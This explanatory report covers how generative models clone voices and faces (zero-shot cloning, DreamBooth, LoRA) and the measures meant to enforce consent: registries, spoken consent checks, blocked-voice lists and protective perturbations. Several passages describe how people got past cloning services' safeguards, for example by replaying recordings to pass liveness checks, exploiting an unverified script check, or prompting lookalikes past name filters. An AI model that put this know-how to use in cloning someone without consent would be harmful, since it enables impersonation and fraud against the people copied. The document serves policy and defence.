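# Enforcing consent over whose voices and likenesses generative models may reproduce

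## How models reproduce a person, and where consent can be enforced

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of examples and then produce new text, images, sound or video. Many can reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness, meaning their recognisable appearance, especially their face. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated voice or image that people would recognise as a particular individual, though statutes that define the term add their own conditions. Making one can require only a few seconds of audio or a handful of photographs, and the subject may not know about it. Developers, platforms and legislatures have responded with measures meant to require the person's consent.

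An anonymous TikTok account named "Nanami", like one of the characters played by the Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda, ran more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal with an AI-generated narrator. Viewers often remarked how much the narrator sounded like Tsuda, who is known for his deep baritone, and by November 2025 the account had more than 200,000 subscribers. Tsuda had not consented to the cloning of his voice, and he sued. The defence replied that the voice resembled his but was not his, and that the videos had not hurt his reputation. ABC News' *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's own voice for the first time in Japan. "The human voice is symbolic of individual personality," the presiding judge said, and using it without permission to exploit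 its commercial appeal infringes publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a person's identity. The court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion of the videos because the account had already closed. Cloning a voice is not in itself wrong, since actors can consent to it. ABC News also notes that Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey made deals in 2025 that let the company ElevenLabs replicate their voices.

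### Three routes to a replica

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. If the training data contained many pictures or recordings of a famous person together with their name, the weights alone may be enough to reproduce that person on request. For someone less famous, a user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of that person's photographs or recordings. The user can also give the model a photograph or recording to imitate at the time of use, without further training.

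These routes store a person's voice or likeness in different places. Training stores it in the original weights, along with everything else the model has learned. Fine-tuning stores it in a changed copy of the weights or in a small file used with the model. When a user supplies a reference recording or photograph, the voice or likeness is only in that file, and the model doesn't change.

The routes can also combine. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, founder of the Chinese technology outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The model produced speech nearly identical to his real voice, although he had supplied no recording, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*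 reports that the model also recreated his office and a view of him from behind. A photograph of his face contains none of these details, and Pan is a popular video maker, so the most likely explanation is that the model had learned them in training and the photograph prompted it to reproduce them. Neither outlet reports a confirmed cause, and a model might guess a passable voice from a person's apparent age and sex, but it is harder to see how it would guess an office.

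### Cloning a voice from a few seconds of audio

Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular person. Zero-shot cloning does this from a short reference recording supplied at the time of use, with no further training.

ZONOS3-Mini, a small speech model that the company Zyphra released in November 2026, shows the steps in cloning a voice. The user supplies a recording of the person and a text for the clone to speak. A separate network, the speaker encoder, reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the voice sounds like. In this model the list has 192 numbers (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*). Such an encoder is trained to produce similar lists for two clips of the same speaker and dissimilar lists for clips of different speakers, whatever the words. The main network then takes the text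 and the embedding and predicts the speech in slices, fifteen per second, each described by ten codes. Finally, a decoder turns the codes into audio.

Instead of using an embedding, some models can place the reference recording itself at the start of the sequence, and the network continues in the same voice. Qwen3-TTS, a family of speech models from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers both methods. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, recommend the embedding for real-time cloning and a recording with its transcript for better prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). In ZONOS3-Mini, the embedding matched the voice more closely, with an average similarity score of 81.2 out of 100, against 69.8 for raw audio.

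Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of reference audio. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly available cloning models and found that similarity to the speaker rose quickly as the reference grew from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, then began to level off. The stronger models kept improving slowly with longer clips, and a few weak ones gained little from any length. A voicemail greeting is therefore about long enough for cloning, though background noise and competing voices in the reference made the clones substantially worse.

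### From noise to a face

Most image generators work by diffusion. The method trains a network to remove noise from pictures, then runs it on pure noise until a picture appears.

In training, the system first compresses each picture into a smaller array of numbers, its latent. It then mixes in random noise:

vₜ = αₜ·v₀ + σₜ·ε

Here v₀ is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of each goes into the mixture at step t. The network receives the noisy latent vₜ, the step number and the picture's caption, and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. Over many pictures, the network learns what images with a given caption tend to look like, because it needs that knowledge to tell picture from noise.

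To generate an image, the software starts with a latent made entirely of noise. The network estimates the noise in it, guided by the user's text, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps repeat until the latent is clean, and a decoder then turns it into pixels. A celebrity's name can be enough to produce the celebrity's face because the text guides every step and the name and face appeared together many times during training. The name of someone who was never in the data produces a stranger's face.

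For such a person, the user has to supply pictures. Many current services accept reference images directly, as speech models accept reference recordings. Pan needed one photograph. Seedance 2.5, which followed in July 2026, accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in one request, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

### Fine-tuning: DreamBooth and LoRA

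DreamBooth is the classic technique for teaching an image model a new face, and it needs only three to five photographs. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The user picks a rare string of letters that the model doesn't associate with anything, such as "sks", and captions the photographs "a sks person". The model is then trained further on those photographs until it produces that face when given the string. The user can then request images of the "sks person" in any setting, as they could with a celebrity's name.

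With so few pictures the model could easily overdo it and start giving every person the same face. DreamBooth therefore adds a second term to the loss. If N stands for the network's noise prediction, the quantity that training minimises, averaged over many random draws, is

‖ε − N(vₜ, t, c)‖² + γ·‖ε′ − N(v′ₜ, t, c′)‖²

The left-hand term uses the subject's photographs with the caption c, which contains the rare string. The right-hand term uses pictures of other people with an ordinary caption c′, each with its own random noise and noise level. It helps the model retain what people in general look like. The factor γ sets the weight of the right-hand term.

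Retraining a whole model this way produces a file as large as the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) produces a much smaller add-on file by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to add to them. For a large grid of weights W, LoRA trains two thin grids, B and A, and the model computes with W + s·B·A, where the user can adjust the strength s. A square grid with 1,024 numbers on each side has about 1.05 million entries. With B and A 64 numbers wide, the correction needs about 131,000, and narrower grids need far fewer. Clark and colleagues used LoRA to teach ZONOS3-Mini 14 accents, and each add-on had 8.9 million numbers, about one per cent of the model's 886 million. An add-on for one person's face works in the same way. Because the files are small and work with any copy of the same model, they are easy to share, and a market in models of real people has grown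 up around them.

Speech models can also learn a particular speaker by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-TTS on recordings of one voice in a single language, and the fine-tuned model produced speech in that voice in all ten of its languages.

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability that its developers left out. Models that generate video with sound from a written description usually don't let users control whose voice speaks. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes turning such a model into a voice cloner with one extra layer and relatively little training. The layer's weights start at zero, so it has no effect until training gradually builds up its influence. In a test with 30 speakers, the converted model matched their voices more closely than five strong purpose-built cloning systems did. Developers who publish a model's weights without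 a cloning feature therefore do not prevent users from adding one.

### How software scores a replica

Researchers usually measure how closely a voice replica resembles its subject using speaker verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The software converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity, (a·b) / (‖a‖‖b‖), is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Papers often multiply it by 100. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the software detects more clones but also mistakes more strangers for the speaker.

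Face recognition works the same way. A detector finds the face, the software crops and straightens it, and a network converts it to an embedding. The score is the similarity between that embedding and embeddings of the person's real photographs. Tests of protections for photographs often also report the share of generated pictures in which the detector finds no face, because a protection also succeeds when it ruins the picture.

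Clark and colleagues tested ZONOS3-Mini on clean speech in 35 languages and on rougher, everyday audio in 20. On clean speech, the clones averaged 81.2 for speaker similarity, while pairs of genuine recordings of the same person averaged 73.8. On everyday audio, the genuine recordings scored higher, at 79.3 against 77.3 for the clones. The clones probably scored higher on clean speech partly because a real person's recordings vary with the microphone, the room and their mood, while a clone sticks to the clip it came from. An earlier version of the model scored 58.0 for similarity to the reference clip but only 52.2 for similarity to another recording of the same speaker. The developers had also rewarded the finished model during training for scoring well on the same verification network that later graded it.

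Different verification networks also give different scores for the same pair of recordings, so a 0.80 in one paper may not mean the same as a 0.80 in another. The comparison for the converted video model used three networks, which is better practice than relying on one. Nobody can tell from such a score whether a listener would be fooled, or whether a court would find that people recognise the person. In Tsuda's case, the audience had been commenting on the resemblance all along.

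### Why most people have nothing to delete

In October 2026, police in Florida said that scammers had cloned the voice of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County sheriff's office, used it to leave a resident a voicemail, and also used his picture. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice* (Cole, 2026) places the call among a spate of scams in several states about missed jury duty and arrest warrants. Moser is not a well-known performer, so it is unlikely that any speech model had learned to associate his name with his voice. The scammers did not need such a model, because a recording of him would be enough to clone his voice.

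Most people, like Moser, have no entry in a generative model's weights that could be deleted, though a celebrity may have something like one. The model learned from other people how to render human voices or faces, and it can apply that general skill to anyone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* that because speech models can copy speakers they never trained on, methods that remove the influence of someone's training recordings "will inevitably fall short". Even a model retrained from scratch without any recordings of Moser could clone his voice from the next voicemail he leaves. Developers can instead make a model refuse or fail when given a particular voice or face, but somebody has to supply the voice or face to be avoided.

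### The points at which someone can enforce consent

Between a person's recording and a harmful replica there are several places where somebody could insist on consent, and a different party controls each.

| Point | Who can act there | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source recordings and photographs | The person, before publishing them | Alter the files slightly so that cloning from them goes wrong |
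| Training data | The developer | Leave out people who object |
| Weights | The developer, before release | Erase a known person, or train the model not to imitate a chosen one |
| Hosted service | The company that runs the model | Ask for proof of consent before generating anything |
| Output | The developer or the service | Add a hidden watermark or a signed label |
| Publication | Social networks and video sites | Search for registered faces and voices, and take down matches |
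| Courts | The person, with a statute or precedent to rely on | Seek damages or an order against the maker, the platform or the supplier of the tool |

Measures at the output, at publication and in court take effect only after a replica exists. Tsuda's remedy came at the last of these stages. The hosted service has an advantage over every other point because the company can see the request, the reference file and the customer's account together before it generates anything. ByteDance used that advantage within days of Pan's video. According to TechNode, its Jimeng app stopped accepting realistic photographs and videos of people as references, and both Jimeng and its sister app Doubao began to require users to record their own face and voice live before creating an avatar of themselves.

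### Three questions for every protection

Whether a protection works depends a good deal on who is running the model and whom they are copying. The relevant questions are whether it still works when the model runs on the user's own computer, whether it still works after fine-tuning, and whether it helps a person who was absent from the training data.

Local use matters because many of the best models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and change them. Examples include Qwen3-TTS, whose licence permits modification, and ZONOS3-Mini. ZONOS3-Mini's compressed versions take up between 0.66 and 1.03 gigabytes, and Clark and colleagues used it to generate speech in real time inside a web browser on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air. Users give up little quality by avoiding the commercial services. In a comparison on clean speech in four languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1 for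 similarity, compared with 82.9 for ElevenLabs' v4 model and 85.0 for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6. When a model runs on a user's own machine, there is no company to ask for consent, and the user can remove any check or watermark that runs as a separate step.

Protections built into a model's weights remain in a downloaded copy, but fine-tuning can undo them. Even if a developer has carefully erased an actor from an image model, a user can restore the likeness with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs only a few photographs and works even if the model never knew the face. Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject may also weaken the erasure by accident. How well the erasure survives such fine-tuning is called its erasure persistence.

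Most people are absent from the training data, so a measure that works only by removing what a model has learned cannot protect them. ByteDance's live check can protect a sheriff's officer as well as a celebrity, because it examines the person at the camera and needs no list of known names. Customers of the hosted app also cannot bypass the check by fine-tuning the model, as long as ByteDance keeps the weights private. But it does not protect anyone from a user who downloads a different model and runs it at home.

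## Opt-out lists and consent checks before generation

Several easily confused systems can limit how AI models use a person's face or voice. A training opt-out lets the owner of a file ask developers not to train on it. A likeness registry records whether and how a person allows others to replicate them. A consent check, such as ByteDance's live recording, runs inside a hosted service and can stop a request before the model generates anything. Even if an actor has opted all her photographs out of training, the opt-out does not stop a customer from uploading a picture of her and asking a service to generate her face.

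### Training opt-outs

Training opt-outs get much of their legal force from European copyright law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the copyright holder has reserved that use. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable so that a crawler (the software that collects pages) can act on it. According to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, publishers have at least ten ways to express a reservation, from a file that covers a whole site to a label inside one image, and these signals sometimes conflict. The best known is robots.txt, a file that website owners originally used to steer search engines. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which held a workshop on the problem in 2024, found that companies running AI crawlers had not coordinated their use of robots.txt and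 treated it in considerably different ways.

The company Spawning built its Do Not Train registry partly for people who have no website to put such a file on. Its search tool, Have I Been Trained, covers the images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned pictures. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that users who find their own pictures there can add them to the registry in bulk. The company also designed a separate file for website owners, and Spawning's *ai.txt* presents this file as a machine-readable reservation under Article 4.

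An entry in the registry covers one file at one address. Spawning acknowledges in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that there is no effective way to register a refusal for a picture wherever it appears, so a photographer whose picture appears on five sites needs five entries. Open Future's *Considerations of opt-out compliance policies* (2024) lists alternatives that can follow a copy to a new address: labels inside the file, watermarks, and identifiers that software calculates from the content. But these still identify a particular recording or picture, while a person's voice is in every recording of them.

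If Steve Moser, the sheriff's officer whose voice scammers cloned in Florida, had opted out every clip on his own website, the opt-out would not have covered a television station's interview with him or a bystander's video of him at a press conference. Those would be separate files with their own addresses and content identifiers. Moser would probably not own the copyright in either. Article 4 lets the copyright holder decide whether to opt out, so the station could leave its footage open to training even if he objected.

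If every copyright holder cooperated, Moser's voice would be missing from the model's weights, even in a downloaded copy, but someone could still clone it from a voicemail.

### Registries of permissions and refusals

A likeness registry has one entry per person instead of one per file. RSL Media, a nonprofit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, opened its Human Consent Registry to the public on 23 June 2026 with a launch at the European Parliament. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reports that individuals can register for free, and agents, guilds and managers can register people through an approved route. Each entry covers a person's name, image, voice, likeness and movement.

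Registrants fill in a form with their name, profession and an identifier, such as a website or social media account. They then choose a level of consent: red for prohibited, yellow for permitted on terms, or green for permitted. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Help Protect Your Likeness* calls the result a Human Consent ID, which developers' systems can check before including any part of the person's likeness in training data. Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* adds that RSL Media verifies registrants' identity and translates their choices into machine-readable signals.

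No developer appears to have committed to consulting the registry. The Next Web names none and points out that RSL Media cannot compel anyone to honour an entry. The law firm Venable writes in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) that the registry's long-term importance depends partly on whether major developers voluntarily build queries into their systems, and also on legislation such as the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress on digital replicas.

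Even a willing developer would have trouble using the registry. Blanchett is easy to look up when a request names her, but when a customer uploads an unlabelled clip of a stranger, there is no name to search for, and a registrant's profession and website don't help identify a voice. To catch that request, the registry would have to hold a voice or face template for each registrant, and the developer would have to compare every upload with all of them.

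The registry may be more useful after a replica has appeared. Newman (2026) reports in *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* that it would create timestamped records of consent and later uses, which regulators and rights holders could use as evidence. A developer that ignored a dated public refusal would find it harder to claim it did not know about the refusal.

Callandor, a Los Angeles company, runs a commercial licensing registry for athletes. In 2026 the Australian footballer Cristian Volpato registered his likeness, voice, movement patterns and performance data there, along with the uses he permits. According to Blake (2026) in *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights*, brands can check those permissions in the registry and run an approved campaign without negotiating a new contract each time. Brands have good reason to check because they want a licence they can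 rely on, but scammers have no such incentive. Blake mentions no developer that consults the registry before its model generates a face.

### A voice-consent check, step by step

A hosted service doesn't need to look the speaker up in a registry if it can require the speaker to take part. The audio-editing company Descript, for example, requires the speaker to record a spoken statement of consent.

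1. The service displays a sentence in which the speaker agrees to the cloning, including a few words that change every time.
2. The speaker reads the sentence aloud within a short time limit.
3. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text and compares it with the sentence on the screen.
4. Speaker verification software compares the embeddings of the statement and the reference recording, and the service refuses the request if they don't match.
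5. Another program looks for signs that the sound came from a loudspeaker or a speech model instead of a person in the room. This is a liveness check.
6. The service files the statement with the customer's account details and unlocks the clone.

Comparing the words prevents a customer from submitting an old interview as consent, and comparing the voices prevents customers from reading the sentence themselves and then cloning somebody else. If both comparisons succeed, they show that someone produced this sentence in this voice within the time limit.

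Matching a speaker's voice while they read a consent statement does not establish that the speaker is a live person. A voice clone made with another system can read any sentence, and speaker verification protects poorly against clones, which can score higher than genuine recordings. The consent check therefore depends on a liveness check, which gets harder to build as speech models improve.

A genuine statement of consent also has limits. The service may not know the speaker's name, and it can't tell whether an employer pressured them. Someone who agreed to a clone for one audiobook may later hear it in an advertisement, unless the service limits the consent to a specific purpose and enforces that limit. People who have already lost the ability to speak cannot pass the check, though a clone made from an old recording could give them back something like their own voice.

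### Tests of commercial voice cloners

In March 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required them only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration.

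The other two of the six companies tried to establish consent with technical safeguards. Resemble AI required audio recorded in real time, but NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* reports that the investigators passed this check by playing a recording. NBC News rates Descript's consent statement as the only somewhat effective safeguard, because it was difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

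Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the test had a small sample and relied on companies' own information, and that some companies did not respond. The test also can't measure what a company does after making a clone, such as closing a scammer's account. But testing with one employee's voice is enough to show that a tick box doesn't stop people who are willing to lie.

Speechify came under scrutiny again in July 2026. The Consumer Federation of America, working with law students at UCLA, opened accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed theirs. By then Speechify's studio product displayed a script for the speaker to read. According to the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the software never compared the recording with the script, and it accepted a pre-recorded clip of different words. Customers could also upload a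 file instead of reading the script. They then ticked a box and typed a name, which the company did not verify.

The testers also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a 2024 robocall in which a fake Biden told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The Consumer Federation of America is arguing a case against Speechify in its complaint to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, but its tests are simple enough for a regulator to repeat. Speechify displayed a sentence and let users record themselves, but it did not make the comparisons needed for the recording to establish consent.

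### Blocked voices

A service can also keep a list of voices that it refuses to clone. ElevenLabs calls its version No-Go Voices, and it covers hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. Such a service usually stores an embedding of each protected voice and compares every uploaded reference recording with all of them. This check works even if the customer doesn't type a name, and whether or not the voice was in the model's training data.

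Such a list gets harder to run as it grows. If the software wrongly matches an innocent voice to any one entry with probability p, and errors on different entries are independent, a list of n voices stops an innocent customer with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Blocked-voice lists suit a few hundred politicians and film stars better than everyone in Florida, because longer lists produce more false matches. If each comparison had a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, a list of 500 voices would stop about 5 per cent of innocent customers, and a list of 10,000 about 63 per cent. A stricter threshold would stop fewer of them but miss more noisy or disguised clips of the protected people.

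### Sora's opt-in likenesses

OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025 with a feature called cameos, later renamed characters, that let people put themselves and their friends into generated videos. The app scanned the user's face and ran a liveness check. TIME reported that the scan provided both the data for generating the person and proof that the person had agreed. Users decided who else could use their cameo and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised to block depictions of public figures who had not recorded a cameo.

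Users generated the likeness of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, during the invitation-only launch, although he had not opted in. He took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, OpenAI, Cranston and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and announced stronger guardrails. NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced the opt-in policy in response to such complaints. But according to the joint statement (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), opt-in had been the policy from the start, so OpenAI had failed to enforce its own rule.

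An opt-in rule is difficult to enforce when a model can already reproduce thousands of celebrities, because the developer needs a working list of those who have not opted in. Cranston had given the app no scan, so the model had most likely learned his face and voice in training. To keep him out, OpenAI had to recognise him in either the user's request or the finished video.

Filters on names can block some requests for a real person's likeness. The news-rating company NewsGuard found that Sora blocked some prompts with famous names, but at least once a vague description without a name produced a lookalike. The Decoder's *The long predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reports that further attempts on 15 and 16 October failed. OpenAI may have tightened the filter, or the first result may have been luck.

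The scan was also open to attack. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, told TIME it had bypassed the impersonation safeguards within 24 hours, using public footage of well-known executives and entertainers. The company sells a competing kind of protection, so it had an interest in the result. Still, any weakness in the scan mattered because the other cameo controls relied on it as evidence of consent.

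People who had died could not record a cameo, and an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the guardrails were there to protect "a living person's likeness". Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, and OpenAI agreed in October to take them down.

People whose likenesses the model had not learned were at first protected in a different way, because a written description was unlikely to reproduce them. OpenAI later weakened this protection. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after attesting that the people in them had consented. OpenAI applied stricter limits to these videos than to characters and watermarked any that users shared. But the people in the photographs took no part in the check, and Consumer Reports had criticised voice cloners a year earlier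 for relying on the same self-declaration.

OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access (OpenAI, *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). The model may return, as The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about its future in October. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a summary for the Chinese site DoNews, identifies the other party as a film-technology startup whose founders include the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head. The two sides had not agreed on terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would receive the model's weights.

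### Who has to act

At launch, Sora would not depict living people unless they opted in, but it would depict copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works. In a memo quoted by TheWrap, SAG-AFTRA's leaders objected that "opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent."

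Some evidence supports their objection. In a survey of 203 professional artists, mostly illustrators, 75 per cent said they wanted to block AI crawlers. Hingle (2026), in *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, reports that only a fraction of artists do so, even on platforms that offer the option, and attributes this to tools that are hard to find and use. The survey's respondents came from Discord channels and professional networks, so they probably knew more about the subject than most. A sheriff's officer who has never heard of robots.txt is even less likely to opt out, but an opt-out system still treats him as having given permission.

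Developers can reasonably argue for opt-out in training, because a dataset of billions of pictures includes more people than any company could contact, many of them unidentified. The argument is much weaker at generation, when a customer has asked for a replica of one particular person. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), a Consumer Reports official's testimony to the US Senate, lists audio editing, film dubbing and automated narration among the legitimate uses of voice cloning. In most of these cases the speaker is the customer or is working with the customer, so reading one sentence aloud to confirm consent is a small burden.

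A registry could even leave people who never register worse off. If a developer finds no entry for Moser in the Human Consent Registry and generates his voice, the developer can claim to have checked. Only a rule that treats a missing entry as a refusal would prevent this, and it would make the red entries unnecessary.

Opt-in also has weaknesses. A strict version would let politicians veto satire about themselves, a problem likeness laws usually address with exceptions. Opt-in also protects people only to the extent that they are free to refuse. Venable warns that powerful business partners could use the consent framework to extract broad AI permissions from performers with little bargaining power. For example, a background actor who needs the job may well consent.

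### The privacy cost of a central store

To block somebody's voice, a service needs a record of what that voice sounds like. The people who object most strongly to replicas would therefore have to hand over the material for making one. Theft of the original recordings would be the most dangerous, since any cloning model could use them. Embeddings are safer, but some models, such as ZONOS3-Mini, can clone a voice from an embedding alone, so a thief could directly use stolen embeddings that were in the right format. Victims could not change their voices as they would a password.

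Commercial registries collect more data than a list of blocked voices needs. Callandor's package for Volpato includes biometric data and a record of how he moves, because brands are paying for an accurate replica. A company also has to manage such data after its plans for it change. Sora's users gave OpenAI scans of their faces for an app that closed within seven months. OpenAI has promised to permanently delete their data after any final export period.

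A spoken consent check can avoid a permanent store of voiceprints. The service compares the recorded consent statement with the reference recording, keeps a note of the result and deletes the voice embeddings of both. It doesn't need anyone else's voiceprint, so the check can protect a person who has never registered anywhere. Deleting the statement too would protect privacy further, but the company would have no recording to produce if the speaker later denied agreeing.

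## Altering recordings and photographs so that they resist cloning

A consent check protects people only if the company running the model uses one. People can also act on their own by altering their recordings and photographs before publishing them. A protective perturbation is a small change to a file that people should hardly notice but that causes a cloning model to produce the wrong voice or face, or nothing usable.

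Because the change is part of the file, the protection doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. A scammer who runs a downloaded model at home starts from the same altered recording as the customer of a hosted service. The perturbation can also help someone who was never in the training data, since it interferes with how a model represents any voice or face. Some developers also design their methods to withstand fine-tuning. No registry or consent check offers all these advantages. However, anyone who has the file can process it again before cloning to remove the perturbation, a step researchers call purification.

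### Finding the right change

A digital recording is a list of samples, numbers that trace the sound wave thousands of times a second. Let x be that list and E(x) the speaker embedding that a cloning model computes from it. The protection software looks for a list of changes d that solves

maximise D(E(x + d), E(x)), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every sample i

D is a distance between embeddings, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The bound e is the most any one sample may change. For a photograph, pixel values take the place of samples.

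This version interferes with cloning from a reference file. To interfere with fine-tuning, the software has to make the training itself fail:

maximise L(M(x + d), x), with the same bound

Here M(x + d) is the model after someone has fine-tuned it on the altered files, and L measures how badly it reproduces the real person. Solving this exactly would take a new training run for every candidate d, so developers approximate the solution.

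For the reference-file version, the software needs a copy of the speaker encoder. It adds faint random noise to the recording, runs the result through the encoder and calculates, for each sample, whether raising or lowering it would move the embedding further away. It then adjusts all the samples slightly, trims any change larger than e and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all shift the encoder's output in the same direction. Suppose an encoder only added up n samples, each multiplied by a weight of size w. Random changes of size e would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about √n·w·e, while coordinated changes would shift it by n·w·e. A three-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has 48,000 samples, so coordinated changes would have about 219 times the effect of random noise at the same volume. Real encoders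 are far more complicated, but they are vulnerable for a similar reason.

The same arithmetic suggests two ways a perturbation can fail. The perturbation is strong because it matches one encoder's weights, so it may not work on an encoder with different weights. Processing the recording or photograph can also disturb the pattern, leaving something closer to ordinary noise.

### How loud a bound of 0.03137 is

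Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, set e to 8/255, or about 0.03137. The fraction comes from research on images, where a pixel usually has 256 levels of brightness. Audio software commonly stores samples on a scale from −1 to 1, and on that scale the bound in decibels relative to full scale, the loudest level a file can hold, is

20·log₁₀(0.03137) ≈ −30

In a 16-bit recording, where samples run from about −32,768 to 32,767, each sample may move by about 1,028 steps.

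A sound 30 decibels below full scale is quiet but not silent, and speech itself usually averages well below full scale. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the perturbation to make it less noticeable, they measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 17.8 decibels, which means the voice had about 60 times the power of the added noise. In a survey of 80 people, respondents judged the protected and original clips to be from the same speaker about 98 per cent of the time, but the average rating for naturalness was only 3.19 out of 5. That is probably adequate for a social media post but too poor for an audiobook.

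The bound is also a poor measure of what people hear, because it treats every sample alike. A hiss that is inaudible behind a loud vowel can be obvious in the pause after it.

### AntiFake and the wrong speaker

The best-known tool for voices is AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang published in 2023. It alters a recording to change its speaker embedding. One version moves the embedding a set distance away from the real speaker's. The other moves it towards another chosen speaker's, so that a cloning model produces fluent speech in somebody else's voice. People help choose that other speaker, because two voices whose embeddings are far apart may still sound alike to a listener.

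The developers could not know which cloning model a scammer would use, so they optimised each perturbation against several encoders at once, hoping that a change that worked against all of them would also work against an unfamiliar one. They also penalised noise in the frequencies that people notice most.

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that AntiFake's protection depends heavily on the cloning model. The researchers cloned protected recordings and submitted the clones to speaker verification software. For the models that AntiFake had been optimised against, the more permissive verifier accepted 3.4 per cent of clones from YourTTS and 1.9 per cent from SV2TTS. The same verifier accepted 43.3 per cent from OpenVoice and 33.1 per cent from SeedVC, which AntiFake had not been optimised against. The researchers had not yet tried to remove the perturbation, so a scammer could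 have got around much of the protection just by trying another program.

### SafeSpeech and training with nothing to learn

A scammer with several minutes of someone's speech can fine-tune a model on it instead of supplying one clip as a reference. Zhang and colleagues designed SafeSpeech for this case.

Their method looks backwards at first, because the perturbation makes the model's error during training smaller. A model learns by correcting its errors. If the altered recording already seems easy to reproduce, training makes few useful corrections and the model learns little about the voice. The researchers measure the error on mel-spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. The software searches for a perturbation that makes this quantity small:

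‖mel(x + d) − mel(y)‖₁ + β·N(y) + α·P(x + d, x)

Here y is the speech that a stand-in model produces from the altered recording. The first term is the model's error, and N(y) measures how far y is from random noise, so the search steers the model towards producing noise. P penalises changes that a listener would notice, and β and α set the weights. Nearly all speech models, whatever their design, learn by matching their output to real recordings, so the researchers expected a perturbation made with one stand-in model to work on others.

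The researchers fine-tuned five models on recordings of a single speaker and counted a voice as cloned if its similarity score was above 0.25. BERT-VITS2, the stand-in model, scored 0.604 after training on clean recordings, 0.472 after training on recordings with random noise added, and 0.204 after training on protected recordings. The clones made from protected recordings were also close to gibberish. Speech recognition software got 99.6 per cent of their words wrong, against 24 per cent for clean recordings. The other four models also scored below 0.25 after training on protected recordings.

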